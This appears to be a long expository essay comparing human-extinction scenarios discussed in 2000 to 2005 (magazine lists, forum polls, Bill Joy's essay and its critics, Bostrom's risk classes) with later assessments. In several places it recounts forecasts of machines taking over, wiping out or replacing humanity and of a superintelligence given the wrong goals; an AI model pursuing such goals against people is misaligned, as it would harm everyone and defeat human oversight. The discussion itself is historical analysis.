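# Human extinction scenarios of 2000 to 2005, compared with later assessments of catastrophic risk

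## What counts as human extinction, and why people asked about it around 2000

Human extinction means the death of every human being. The idea is fairly recent. Most naturalists denied that any species could die out until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed, around 1800, that giant bones from Siberia and North America came from mammoths and mastodons. Even then, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everybody was the eventual running-down of the universe, until nuclear weapons changed their view in the second half of the twentieth century (Beard and Torres, 2024, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*).

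Discussion of human extinction widened between 2000 and 2005, as magazine writers, web forum users, scientists and philosophers listed ways humanity might end, including war, disease, famine, asteroids, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) and machines taking over. They disagreed about which threats belonged on the lists. Some thought new technology was far more dangerous than anything in nature, and others doubted that natural disasters or accidents in physics laboratories could cause extinction at all. More than twenty years later, we can check some of that reasoning, but only if we use terms consistently, because the figures from those years often describe different events.

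### Four terms and four awkward cases

A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Researchers often set the threshold at 10% of people or at one billion deaths. A billion deaths is the higher threshold, equal to 17.5% of the roughly 5.7 billion people alive in 1996 and about 12% of people alive today. *Collapse of civilisation* is the lasting loss of large-scale industry, government and trade, again with survivors.

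In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as a threat whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If such a threat comes true, the result is an existential disaster. Extinction is the obvious example, but the definition also covers humanity surviving forever in a stunted condition.

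Four cases show where the terms part company.

| Case | Extinction? | Global catastrophe? | Collapse of civilisation? | Existential disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war leaves a million survivors | No | Yes | Almost certainly | Only if they never recover |
| A stable tyranny rules the world | No | Not necessarily | No | Yes, if it is permanent |
| A plague kills 99% of people | No | Yes | Probably | Only if the survivors never recover |
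| Machine descendants replace all humans | Yes | No, since nobody survives | No, for the same reason | Depends on the machines |

The "no" for the war is provisional because a million people scattered over five continents in bands of fifty are much worse placed than a million on one undamaged island. If the bands die out over three centuries, the war will have caused extinction. Bostrom left open whether people in stone-age conditions would be hardier than other animals. He also doubted that they could recover, since earlier generations had already burned the most accessible coal and oil, though he acknowledged that surviving records of our technology would help.

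A plague that killed 99% of people today would leave roughly the population of Germany alive, with the mines, libraries and power stations still standing. When the disease myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every 1,000 rabbits that caught it, according to Leslie (1996) in *The end is nigh*, but Australia still has rabbits. The same death rate, with every person on Earth infected, would have left about 11 million people alive in 1996. Evidence that a disease could kill 99% of people is therefore weak evidence that it could kill everyone.

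Whether a tyranny counts as an existential risk for Bostrom depends on how long it lasts. He excluded a Nazi-style empire that fell after ten years, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to make itself immune to revolt would count, even if it killed no one. Because existential risk includes such outcomes as well as extinction, a person's estimate of it is usually higher than their estimate of extinction.

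Machine descendants are the exception. If they replace us, humans are extinct on the plain definition, even if nobody is killed. But the machines are themselves "Earth-originating intelligent life", so on Bostrom's definition there may have been no disaster. Bostrom's encyclopedia entry *Extinction, Human* lists re-engineering the species and copying minds into computers among the threats to human survival, then adds that whether this would be bad presumably depends on what humans become. Leslie reported that several researchers in artificial intelligence thought replacement might be a good thing, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and cleverer than people. He replied that nobody knows whether a computer, however clever, would be conscious. That disagreement is about what is worth preserving, so estimates of probability cannot settle it.

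Loose use of these terms has distorted at least one well-known estimate. According to Beard and Torres, the astronomer Martin Rees in 2003 put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Later summaries have reported this as a 50% chance of extinction, which is a far stronger claim.

### Comparing probabilities over different periods

Estimates come per year, per century, "by 2100" or "within five centuries", and nobody can compare them until they cover the same span. Suppose that the probability of extinction in any one period is p. The chance of getting through that period is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n such periods in a row is (1 − p)^n. The probability P that extinction happens at some point in the n periods is whatever remains:

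P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For very small risks, this gives almost the same result as multiplying. A danger with a one in ten million chance each year has about a one in 100,000 chance each century. For larger risks, multiplying gives too high a figure. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% a century, but multiplying would give 100%. The formula for converting the risk over a long period to the risk over a shorter one is p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

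John Leslie's estimate most needs this treatment. In *The End of the World* (1996), Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies a risk of at least 30%. At a constant rate, a 30% risk over five centuries is 1 − 0.7^(1/5), or about 6.9%, per century. Dividing 30% by five gives 6%, which is too low because a 6% risk per century compounds to only 26.6% over five centuries.

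Quoting 9% per century for the book is a mistake in the other direction, since that would come to nearly 38% over the five centuries. The figure probably comes from a different estimate by Leslie. In a newspaper article of February 1996, a month before the book was due out, he put the risk at 40%, and 40% over five centuries works out at 9.7% per century.

The constant rate is only a convention, and Leslie's own estimates show how misleading it can be. He wrote in the article that he had first put the five-century risk at about 5%, before a more abstract argument made him raise it. Six years later, Leslie (2002), in *'Doom soon' scenarios*, put humanity's chance of surviving for *millions* of years at about 80%, again leaving the abstract argument aside. Spread evenly over even one million years, a 20% risk is about 0.002% per century, whereas 5% over five centuries is about 1% per century.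 If his view had not changed between the two works, he expected about a quarter of the total risk to fall in the first five hundred years. An author who expects risk to be concentrated in this way will find 6.9% too low for the coming century and too high for some later one.

The same arithmetic can combine separate dangers. Leslie declined to add up the risks on his list, reasoning that the total could not exceed 100%. Ronald Bracewell, a Stanford electrical engineer who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), objected that actuaries combine risks of death every day. He was right about the method. If ten independent dangers each carry a 10% risk, the chance of surviving them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the total risk is about 65%. But the dangers on Leslie's list are not independent, since a collapsing environment makes war more likely and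 a war may spread disease. It is also unclear where the probability for each danger would come from.

### Measured frequencies and degrees of belief

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, set out two things that a probability such as 1% can mean. On the *frequentist* view, it is a rate in past observations, such as the number of events per year. On the *Bayesian* view, it is the strength of a person's belief, which that person should justify with reasons and revise as evidence comes in.

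Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can establish a rate for it, as Rowe and Beard (2018) conclude in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. The most that anyone can measure is the rate of something that might lead to it. Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, or about 0.02% per century. But that is the probability of an impact, and how large the body must be to kill everyone is a judgement (he thought probably three to ten kilometres). Even the estimate of extinction risk from asteroids, the best measured of these risks, therefore depends partly on judgement. Estimates for many other dangers rest on little else. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on such risks and found that 45%, including every source on artificial intelligence,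 relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

A degree of belief can still be a sensible guide to action. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not, however many times the test was repeated. Bostrom nevertheless counted it as a real risk at the time of the test, because people have to decide with the knowledge they have.

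Nobody can score such beliefs afterwards. Bostrom remarked that even a betting market would not help, since only a fool would bet on human extinction with no chance of collecting. Leslie called his first figure of 5% a "guesstimate", then raised it to 40% without learning anything new about bombs or germs. He was persuaded by the Doomsday argument, which reasons from our place in the order of human births. *Apocalypse not just now*, a review in the London Review of Books, treated that argument as a case of "probabilistic illusion". A reader who rejects it should go back to something like Leslie's 5%, or 1% per century. It is worth asking what any estimate from this period would have been without a similarly contested step.

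### The setting

Fear of nuclear war had been receding for a decade. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded by Manhattan Project scientists, uses a "Doomsday Clock" to show how great it thinks the danger is. In 1991 it set the clock to seventeen minutes to midnight, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. Leslie thought the relief was premature, because the bombs still existed and accidental war might be more likely than ever. But his book listed nuclear war as only one of more than twenty dangers, including chemical pollution, annihilation by extraterrestrials and an unwillingness to rear children. The publisher billed it as the first comprehensive survey, although Isaac Asimov had surveyed such dangers in *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979.

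Scientists had meanwhile begun to take the threat of asteroids seriously. Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and the identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 persuaded most scientists that sudden worldwide catastrophes happen. Astronomers began to map the objects that might hit Earth, but had catalogued only a small fraction of them when Bostrom wrote.

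Genetics and computing were moving faster than either. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every infected mouse. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was predicting that machines would become conscious and then outthink us. In *A million and one means to the end*, Irwin (2002) relayed the possibilities that such machines might dominate humanity, wipe it out or merge with it. Transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, were among the keenest readers of such forecasts. They took the dangers of these technologies seriously partly because they wanted the technologies so much. They had found one another over the internet in the 1990s, and Bostrom was one of them.

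The attacks of September 2001 changed which extinction scenarios seemed plausible, though they did not measurably raise the risk of extinction. A year later, Irwin linked them to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground, in which members of a religious sect killed 12 people, and to the prospect of such groups obtaining germs or nuclear bombs. In the same week, Leslie named biological warfare as the most likely cause of early human extinction. Bostrom had finished his paper before the attacks and added a note that American defence priorities had since shifted in the direction he wanted.

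The discussion was also opening up to people outside academic philosophy. In May 1996, Times Higher Education's *Reasons to be fearful* advertised an online discussion with Leslie about the Doomsday argument and other threats to humanity. It would run throughout June and cost $25 to join. By 2000, anyone with a web connection could discuss the end of the world on a public forum for free.

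## What popular lists and internet forums feared

Magazine writers and forum users around 2000 put asteroids, pollution, nuclear war and alien invasion on the same lists, usually without saying how likely any of them was. In one forum's poll, which drew only 55 voters, most chose environmental ruin or human violence. Machines and nanotechnology came up mainly among technology enthusiasts, many of them responding to a single essay.

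### Discover's twenty ways

The most complete popular list appeared in October 2000, in the twentieth-anniversary issue of the American science magazine Discover. Powell and Martindale (2000), in *20 Ways the World Could End*, began with the fact that 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct. They added the Doomsday argument, which had persuaded Leslie to raise his estimate of the risk. They reasoned that the odds of witnessing doomsday are highest when the most people are alive, so the present is "not such an improbable time" for it.

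They sorted the twenty dangers into four groups but did not rank them. In 2010, for the magazine's thirtieth anniversary, Powell revisited the same twenty in *30 Ways the World Could End* and rated each as plausible, extremely unlikely or indeterminate. The last label was for things that have never happened or lie beyond science.

| Group | Danger | Treatment in 2000 | Rating in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
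| Natural | Asteroid or comet impact | Half a mile wide: humans probably survive, civilisation might not. Fifty miles wide: the end of nearly all higher life | Plausible |
| Natural | Gamma-ray burst from merging stars | Would strip away the ozone layer; odds hard to estimate | Extremely unlikely |
| Natural | Collapse of the vacuum (empty space shifts to a more stable state) | "Not very likely", according to a physicist | Indeterminate |
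| Natural | Rogue black hole | Could throw Earth out of its orbit; "not terribly likely" | Extremely unlikely |
| Natural | Giant solar flare | Could "fry Earth", but the sun seems not to produce them | Extremely unlikely |
| Natural | Reversal of Earth's magnetic field | Perhaps overdue, but past reversals left no mark on the fossil record | Plausible |
| Natural | Flood-basalt volcanism (lava pouring out for centuries) | "We're ripe for another" | Plausible |
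| Natural | Global epidemic | Worst case is a strain that outruns us or resists every drug | Plausible |
| Human-triggered | Global warming | Might run away until Earth resembles Venus, after "a lot of warming" | Plausible |
| Human-triggered | Ecosystem collapse | Pollinating insects might die out and crops fail | Plausible |
| Human-triggered | Biotechnology disaster | Terrorists might build an airborne Ebola virus | Plausible |
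| Human-triggered | Particle accelerator mishap | A panel had found it "pretty much impossible" | Extremely unlikely |
| Human-triggered | Nanotechnology disaster | Self-copying machines might destroy all life in days | Indeterminate |
| Human-triggered | Environmental toxins | Dioxins might reduce fertility; many scientists disagree | Plausible |
| Self-destruction | Global war | Unlikely today, but the bombs remain | Plausible |
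| Self-destruction | Robots take over | "Yawn" | Indeterminate |
| Self-destruction | Mass insanity | Lives of 200 years might overload the brain | Extremely unlikely |
| Greater force | Alien invasion | Visitors might swat us aside while taking resources | Indeterminate |
| Greater force | Divine intervention | Armed doomsday cults are the more practical worry | Indeterminate |
| Greater force | It was all a dream | A Taoist parable about a butterfly | Indeterminate |

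Many of these scenarios stop well short of extinction. The entry on epidemics gives figures for the Black Death, which killed one European in four, and the influenza of 1918 and 1919, which killed at least 20 million people, but most people survived both. On war, Powell and Martindale counted almost 19,000 active American and Russian warheads and warned of accidental launches and of biological weapons, which are cheap and easy to hide. They did not explain how a war would kill the last survivors. Nor did they mention nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities might cause, although it was the best-known reason to think a nuclear war could kill people far from any bomb.

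Powell and Martindale took the robot threat least seriously. They wrote that films and comic books had promised a takeover for decades, and there were "still- no smart robots". They also reported the forecasts of Moravec and of Marvin Minsky, an artificial-intelligence expert at MIT, who expected people to copy their brains into machines one day. But they compared the idea with the panic over virtual reality around 1989, when journalists had called the new headsets "electronic LSD". That panic died down once people had tried a headset.

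The list was partly entertainment, as its last entry shows, and should not be read as a statement of what its writers believed. Looking back in 2010, Powell suggested that people enjoy such speculation because it makes them feel safe, since the end of the world, unlike cancer, is too grand to seem connected with their own lives. He also noticed that the favourite doomsday changes with the times, from nuclear war in the 1980s to asteroids in the 1990s, and then to a terrorist's germ weapon after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. If he was right, we can learn a good deal from a popular list about what had recently been in the news or at the cinema.

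### "Ripe for another"

The volcano entry contains an error that also turns up on the forums. The last great outpouring of lava built the Columbia River plateau, in the north-west of the United States, about 17 million years ago, and from this Powell and Martindale concluded that we are ripe for another. In 2010 Powell wrote that eruptions on this scale happen roughly every 25 million years. If they came at regular intervals, the next would be about eight million years away. If they come at random, the time since the last one makes no difference, and the chance that one begins during a lifetime of 70 years is

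70 ÷ 25,000,000 ≈ 1 in 360,000

or about 0.0003%. On neither assumption are we "ripe". And this is only the chance of an eruption. Powell and Martindale linked two earlier outpourings, in India and Siberia, with mass extinctions, but they did not link the Columbia River one with any, so the chance of extinction must be lower still.

The 2010 ratings also fail to separate the chance that an event will happen from the chance that it will cause extinction. Powell called a reversal of the magnetic field plausible because one is nearly certain to happen within a few hundred thousand years, but added that there is no evidence that reversals are deadly. He put epidemics, global warming and toxins in the top group because they "are here now", though he doubted that any of them could wipe out humanity. "Plausible" therefore means that the event will probably happen, not that it will probably cause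 extinction.

Forum users also reasoned about when the next extinction was due. In *How long will we last?*, a discussion on CodeProject, a website for programmers, one man said that we were about halfway between global extinctions. Another, Wulff, replied that he had heard we were more than a million years overdue for one, and six thousand years overdue for a reversal of the poles. Neither gave a source. Even if one of them had remembered correctly, the figure would have helped predict the next century only if extinctions happened at regular intervals.

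Discover treated 17 million years without a great eruption as a reason to expect one, but a few decades without smart robots as a reason not to expect any. If anything, the magazine should have reasoned the other way. The rate of eruptions hardly changes from one century to the next, so a long gap does not make one more likely. The chance of building an intelligent machine depends on what engineers know, and they know more each year, so past failures are a poor guide to whether they will succeed.

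### How the list changed as people copied it

Two years after Discover's list, Irwin published hers in Times Higher Education. It gives the same estimate of ten million black holes in the galaxy and the same 5% weakening of the magnetic field over a century, and some of its phrases match Discover's word for word. A researcher who treated the two articles as separate signs of public concern would count much of the same material twice.

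Copying could also make a danger sound greater or nearer. Sturmgewehr, a member of a forum for Civilization computer game players, posted a summary of the Discover article that someone had apparently prepared for a website called the Global Ideas Bank. The summary omits the "Yawn", and its robot entry now states that "serious scientists give credence to this possibility". It also omits the remark that past magnetic reversals left no mark on the fossil record. Discover had supposed that it would take a lot of warming to turn Earth into another Venus, but in the summary unnamed people predict that a typical day on Earth "could soon mirror that on Venus".

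Others passed on only the parts that interested them. On 23 September 2000, just after the October issue appeared, Molloy (2000), in *Doomsday scenarios*, forwarded two of the twenty entries, nanotechnology and robots, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists. He added no comment and left out the other eighteen dangers, including war and disease.

### A poll of 55 people

On 13 June 2005, a member of the science discussion website Physics Forums started a poll titled *How do you think the world will end* (mrfeathers, 2005). The poll offered six answers, and mrfeathers soon confirmed that the question was about the human race, not the planet.

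| Answer offered | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An environmental disaster | 19 | 34.5% |
| A worldwide "free-for-all deathmatch" among angry citizens | 9 | 16.4% |
| Air and water become too toxic to live with | 9 | 16.4% |
| Nuclear attack by warring countries or terrorists | 8 | 14.5% |
| We desert planet Earth | 7 | 12.7% |
| A new disease wipes out all humans | 3 | 5.5% |

One user objected that the first and third answers seemed closely related. Together they received 28 votes (51%), while the deathmatch and the nuclear attack together received 17 (31%). Environmental ruin and violence therefore took 82% of the vote, but they made up four of the six answers, so random voting would have given them 67%. The poll had no answer for people who feared machines or an asteroid, or for those who expected humanity to survive. mrfeathers admitted to having probably left out "a few scientific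 reasons" and asked people to post them.

The answers were vague as well. Another user asked whether floods caused by global warming counted as an environmental disaster or belonged with the toxic air and water. A month later, somebody pointed out that deserting the planet, which seven people had voted for, was not a form of extinction.

The 55 voters were not a random sample. They were people who liked physics, happened to see the thread and chose to vote, and there is no way to calculate how far they differed from everyone else. Even in a random sample of that size, the leading figure of 34.5% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The question also assumed that humanity would end and asked only how. A vote for environmental disaster meant that the voter thought it the most likely cause if humanity did end, so someone who thought extinction almost impossible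 could have voted the same way as someone who expected it within a century. The poll does show that environmental ruin came readily to these people's minds in 2005 and that a new disease did not, even though it was one of the options.

Some of the replies are more informative than the votes because they give reasons. One user rejected most of the answers, arguing that enough people would survive a nuclear war to keep the species going, that somebody is always immune to a disease, and that a deathmatch must have a winner, who might be a woman pregnant with twins. That left a ruined environment or a comet. Another user replied that a disaster would not have to kill everyone directly, because a population that falls below a certain size tends to die out instead of recovering. Most of the later argument about extinction depends on the question these two users raised, which is what happens to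 the survivors.

### Programmers after September 2001

The thirteen participants in the CodeProject discussion could raise whatever they liked, and there was no poll. The discussion probably took place in late 2001, since one man mentioned the attacks of 11 September and another's signature included a quotation dated 29 October 2001. Nish Nishant, who started it, had noticed that some people expected humanity to vanish before 2200. He thought even another 50,000 years would be a poor showing, since the dinosaurs had lasted at least 50 million.

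Tim Smith thought the pessimists were talking rubbish. He wrote that only a large impact could wipe out the human race, which he expected to be "alive and well" in a million years. People had once believed that the longbow would destroy humanity, he argued. Wulff thought the danger lay in human character, because people will put aside basic morality to gain power. He thought one such person with a thermonuclear device and a belief in God would be enough. He also had Saddam Hussein's biological weapons in mind.

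Smith replied that the Earth is extremely resilient and had recovered from impacts that wiped out almost all life. Wulff answered that the life had not survived. On the question of extinction, Wulff's point was stronger, because a species that died in the first winter would not benefit from the planet's recovery ten million years later. Smith made a better argument when he complained that blaming "men of power" was an excuse for doing nothing, though Wulff insisted that he recycled, gave to Oxfam and owned a flock of goats.

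Several people thought humans could escape extinction by settling in space. Funkenbusch, in *How long will we last?*, argued that if humans spread across the galaxy, some would survive whatever happened to the Earth. Andrew Torrance objected that nobody could travel faster than light, so anyone who set out for another star would return to find friends and family dead. "We are marooned on this planet", he wrote, adding that people were ruining it in the groundless hope that their descendants would find another. His objection does not rule out a settlement on Mars. Another participant thought that a new cold age would arrive within 50 to 100 years, unless a nuclear winter came first.

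Not everyone minded the prospect of extinction. Daniel Turini said he would throw a party if humanity were going to vanish tomorrow, and that he did not care whether his distant descendants lived, since he would not be there. Chris Maunder suspected that people would think very differently about the future if everyone lived to 200. The thirteen participants, who all worked with computers, wrote thirty posts about the end of humanity, and none of them mentioned machines taking over.

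### Arguments over Bill Joy's essay

Forum users did discuss machines when somebody else raised the subject. In March 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in Wired magazine that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could make humans extinct. On 21 March a user called Concealed shared the essay on Slashdot, a technology news site, in a post titled *Why The Future Doesn't Need Us*, which drew 408 comments. A fair number of them were about vi, a text editor that Joy had written in the 1970s and that some readers still disliked.

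One Slashdot comment, which other users gave the top score of five, rejected the idea of a sudden replacement. Its writer expected people to improve their genes little by little and connect hardware to their brains, until their descendants were no longer quite human. Nobody would be able to say when the change had happened, just as nobody can name the day apes became people. Another highly rated comment compared intelligent machines to children, whose parents want them to go further than they did themselves. Neither writer disputed Joy's forecast that human beings as we know them might disappear, but both denied that this would be a loss.

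Other users disputed the forecast. One argued that machines would have no reason to fight people, since they would need only electricity and space for solar panels, and that fearing them made as much sense as expecting orange trees to compete with polar bears. This assumes that machines will not want anything that people are using. Others said that computers could not yet play a decent game of Command & Conquer, or that governments, not lone individuals, had done all the mass killing of the twentieth century. Some users were more frightened than Joy's critics, but of something else. One expected that between 2020 and 2030 computers would become powerful enough to simulate a brain, and asked what would happen to people once a machine cost less than keeping a worker alive.

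One commenter took grey goo, an accident in which self-copying machines consume all living matter, more seriously than any other threat. He still wanted the research to go ahead, because it might make him immortal and he would be dead in seventy years without it. He apologised to any future generations who "get gooed". Another user told him he had no right to risk everyone else's life to save his own.

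The next day Meade (2000) posted the essay to MetaFilter, a smaller community site, under the title *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and got eight comments, including his own. The best exchange was about who could build such things. A user called plinth said that anyone can read how a transistor works but hardly anyone can make one without specialised equipment, and he expected nanotechnology to be harder to make than nuclear weapons. Another user replied that nobody needs to make transistors, because shops sell them, and that in thirty years a malicious hobbyist might assemble something nasty from cheap parts. So the disagreement came down to whether the dangerous components would ever be on general sale. Plinth doubted that anyone could build self-copying machines and said he would worry about genetic engineering first. Someone on Slashdot had reached the same conclusion, arguing that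 living things, unlike robots, already copy themselves.

Steven Den Beste, who had done drills for Russian bombs as a schoolboy, told MetaFilter that Joy's fears were small compared with those of the Cold War, and that he had lost count of the times people had announced the end of the human race. Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the people who made them, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because nobody would survive to observe a correct one. A Slashdot user had made part of this point the day before, writing that surviving one crisis through luck and skill is no reason to walk into another.

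### Hal Finney's shorter list

In February 2002 Stephen Petranek of Discover gave a TED talk, *10 ways the world could end* (Petranek, 2002), that cut the twenty dangers down to ten. What seems to be the same ten soon reached the Extropians. Asteroids came first, rogue black holes second and epidemics third, followed by solar flares, magnetic reversal, biotechnology, particle accelerators, ecosystem collapse, aliens and a loss of the will to live. The list left out war, global warming, robots and nanotechnology. It is hard to see why black holes ranked second, since Discover had written that one was not terribly likely to come our way.

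Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on encryption software, reviewed the ten scenarios on 25 February in *Top 10 ways the world will end* (Finney, 2002). He rejected depression because people who were not depressed would have more children, and aliens because it would be a strange coincidence if they arrived just as humans were about to transform themselves with technology. He dismissed the astronomical and geological dangers as too rare to matter much within a few centuries, and the accelerator because cosmic rays strike the atmosphere with more energy than any machine could produce.

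That left ecosystem collapse, biotechnology and epidemics, which he regarded as variations on one theme. He added nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence, two of Joy's dangers that Petranek had omitted, but did not add nuclear war. If humans were extinct a century from now, he wrote, one of these five would probably be the cause, but he was "not sure how to rank their likelihood". Like the Physics Forums poll, this claim is about how extinction would happen if it occurred. He did not estimate whether it would occur.

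Unlike the magazines, Finney had given a reason for striking each danger off the list. In *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, written the same evening, Atkins (2002) recommended Bostrom's paper on existential risks as "one of the more definitive works in this area". Atkins was writing from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an organisation concerned with the risks of machine intelligence.

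## The view that new technology was the main danger

Bill Joy, Nick Bostrom and Martin Rees all thought that the worst dangers of the new century would come from technologies nobody had yet built. Nuclear weapons are so hard to make that only governments have managed it, but the technologies that worried these three men would be cheaper, and a small group or even one person might use them to do enormous harm. The three disagreed about the remedy. The two famous estimates from this side of the debate, Bostrom's 25% and Rees's 50%, refer to different events.

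### Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction. He took it seriously this time because he respected Kurzweil, who had built the first reading machine for the blind.

His argument begins with the weapons of the twentieth century. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and closely guarded information, and germ and gas weapons tended to need large programmes. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need none of these. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. Their products could also copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, so the damage depends on how many the attacker can build, but an attacker with something that copies itself has to build only one.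 Ten doublings turn one copy into about a thousand, and thirty into about a billion.

Joy expected the new technologies to be harder to control than the bomb had been in 1945. Governments developed the bomb in their own laboratories and could keep the results secret for a while, whereas companies were developing the new technologies to sell them. He also thought there might be no warning. The last step towards the bomb had been large and difficult, but a machine or organism that copies itself in the wild might appear as abruptly as the first cloned mammal had.

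Joy's dates were specific enough to check. He thought computer chips would keep improving for another thirty years, which would make the machines of 2030 a million times as powerful as a personal computer of 2000 and make an intelligent robot possible. That date no longer looks early for machines that rival people at most intellectual work. He also thought it quite likely that somebody would make the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build almost anything molecule by molecule, within twenty years, but nobody did. His reason for expecting them was weak. Physicists had once persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work at all, and he changed his mind in 1999 when one of them told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Such circuits cannot copy themselves, and Joy expected them to lead to machines that could mainly because he thought the profits from molecular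 circuits would pay for the rest of nanotechnology.

He relied on other people's estimates of the risk. He quoted Leslie's figure of at least 30% but left out that it covered five centuries, so it reads like a risk facing his own readers. In a note he added that the figure would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the Doomsday argument, although that argument had already raised Leslie's estimate.

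Joy rejected two other remedies before settling on his own. He thought that moving into space would abandon most people and that the dangers might follow those who left. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield that would act as an artificial immune system for the living world, but Joy thought it might attack what it was meant to protect, as immune systems sometimes do. He concluded that people would have to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, a policy he called relinquishment. His model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, made because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take, and he admitted that companies and individuals would lose some privacy.

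The precedent of giving up biological weapons is less encouraging than he made it sound. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against them but ran a large secret germ-weapons programme. Giving up parts of genetics would also mean losing many medicines and products, which giving up germ weapons did not.

### The reply that society adapts too

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher in social and cultural studies at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, complained that futurologists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every later step as trivial once somebody has taken the first. Joy had gone from computer simulations of molecular machines to molecular machines out of control, and from a self-copying protein fragment to a species of robots. Brown and Duguid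 expected regulations, diversions and controls at every stage.

Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of the reply, they recalled a physicist who promised in 1940 that uranium would heat people's houses and drive their cars. As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100, because protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and the producers of rival fuels had all hindered the industry's expansion. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until shoppers and farmers turned against them. The company behind StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the crops that StarLink had contaminated.

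Brown and Duguid thought Joy was repeating the mistake of the economist Thomas Malthus, who had expected population to double every generation while food supplies grew only by equal steps. Over two centuries, that meant 256 times as many people (eight doublings) and nine times as much food. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. They suggested that prophets like Malthus turn out wrong partly because people hear the warning and act on it, and they hoped Joy would be wrong in the same way. This makes their view hard to test, because a century without disaster would fit it whether the danger was imaginary or the warning worked.

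The examples are also poor comparisons for what Joy feared. A power station needs a licence, investors and a site with neighbours, and a new maize needs farmers to plant it and people to eat it, so society has many chances to reject them. Someone who wants to release a lethal virus doesn't need customers, and Joy himself had drawn this distinction when he wrote that the new weapons would not require large facilities. People were also able to turn against nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because nearly everyone had survived them.

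Their stronger argument is that nothing can copy itself without food, energy and somewhere to live. An invasive seaweed was spreading off the coasts of France and California because nothing there ate it and the seaweeds it displaced, unlike people facing an epidemic, could not organise against it. An artificial device could at first copy itself only in conditions its makers controlled. This is a good reason to doubt that a plague of tiny machines could arrive suddenly. It is less reassuring about engineered germs, because germs have already evolved to live in human bodies.

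Their claims about machines have aged worst. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was about as far as ever from giving a machine a five-year-old's learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills. They argued that robots and programs would not threaten society at least until the machines could enter a debate, survive a committee meeting or pass a law. AI systems now debate fluently, work in teams and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Joy may still be wrong about extinction, but the incompetence of machines is no longer a reason to think so.

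### Bostrom's four classes and eleven bangs

Bostrom agreed with Joy that new technology was the main danger, but he sorted the possible disasters much more carefully. He divided them into four classes, taking some of their names from T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper".

A *bang* is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that wipes out intelligent life from Earth. In a *crunch*, people live on but never develop into what Bostrom called posthumanity, a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. They might use up the resources they need, or a world government might stop progress. In a *shriek*, posthumans appear, but their world is narrow and undesirable. For example, a human mind copied into a computer might make itself vastly more intelligent and then prevent anyone else from doing the same. In a *whimper*, a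 posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses whatever we would value in it, perhaps because those who devote everything to growth drive out those who keep some time for play.

Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and gave shrieks a "substantial probability". He listed eleven bangs.

| Rank | Bang | Bostrom's main reason or remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Destructive machines look easier to build than a defence against them |
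| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | Nobody can be sure that people would survive an all-out war, and arsenals may grow again |
| 3 | We live in a simulation and it gets shut down | Nobody has refuted the argument that we may be in one |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers might give it the wrong goals by mistake |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | Cures may not keep pace with weapons |
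| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo) | Careful engineers could prevent it, but an arms race might make them careless |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | It would be foolish to think the list complete |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Impossible on current theories, but physicists keep finding strange things |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | Travel and city life help a new disease to spread |
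| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A real but very small risk |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Technology will, he hoped, counteract it in time |

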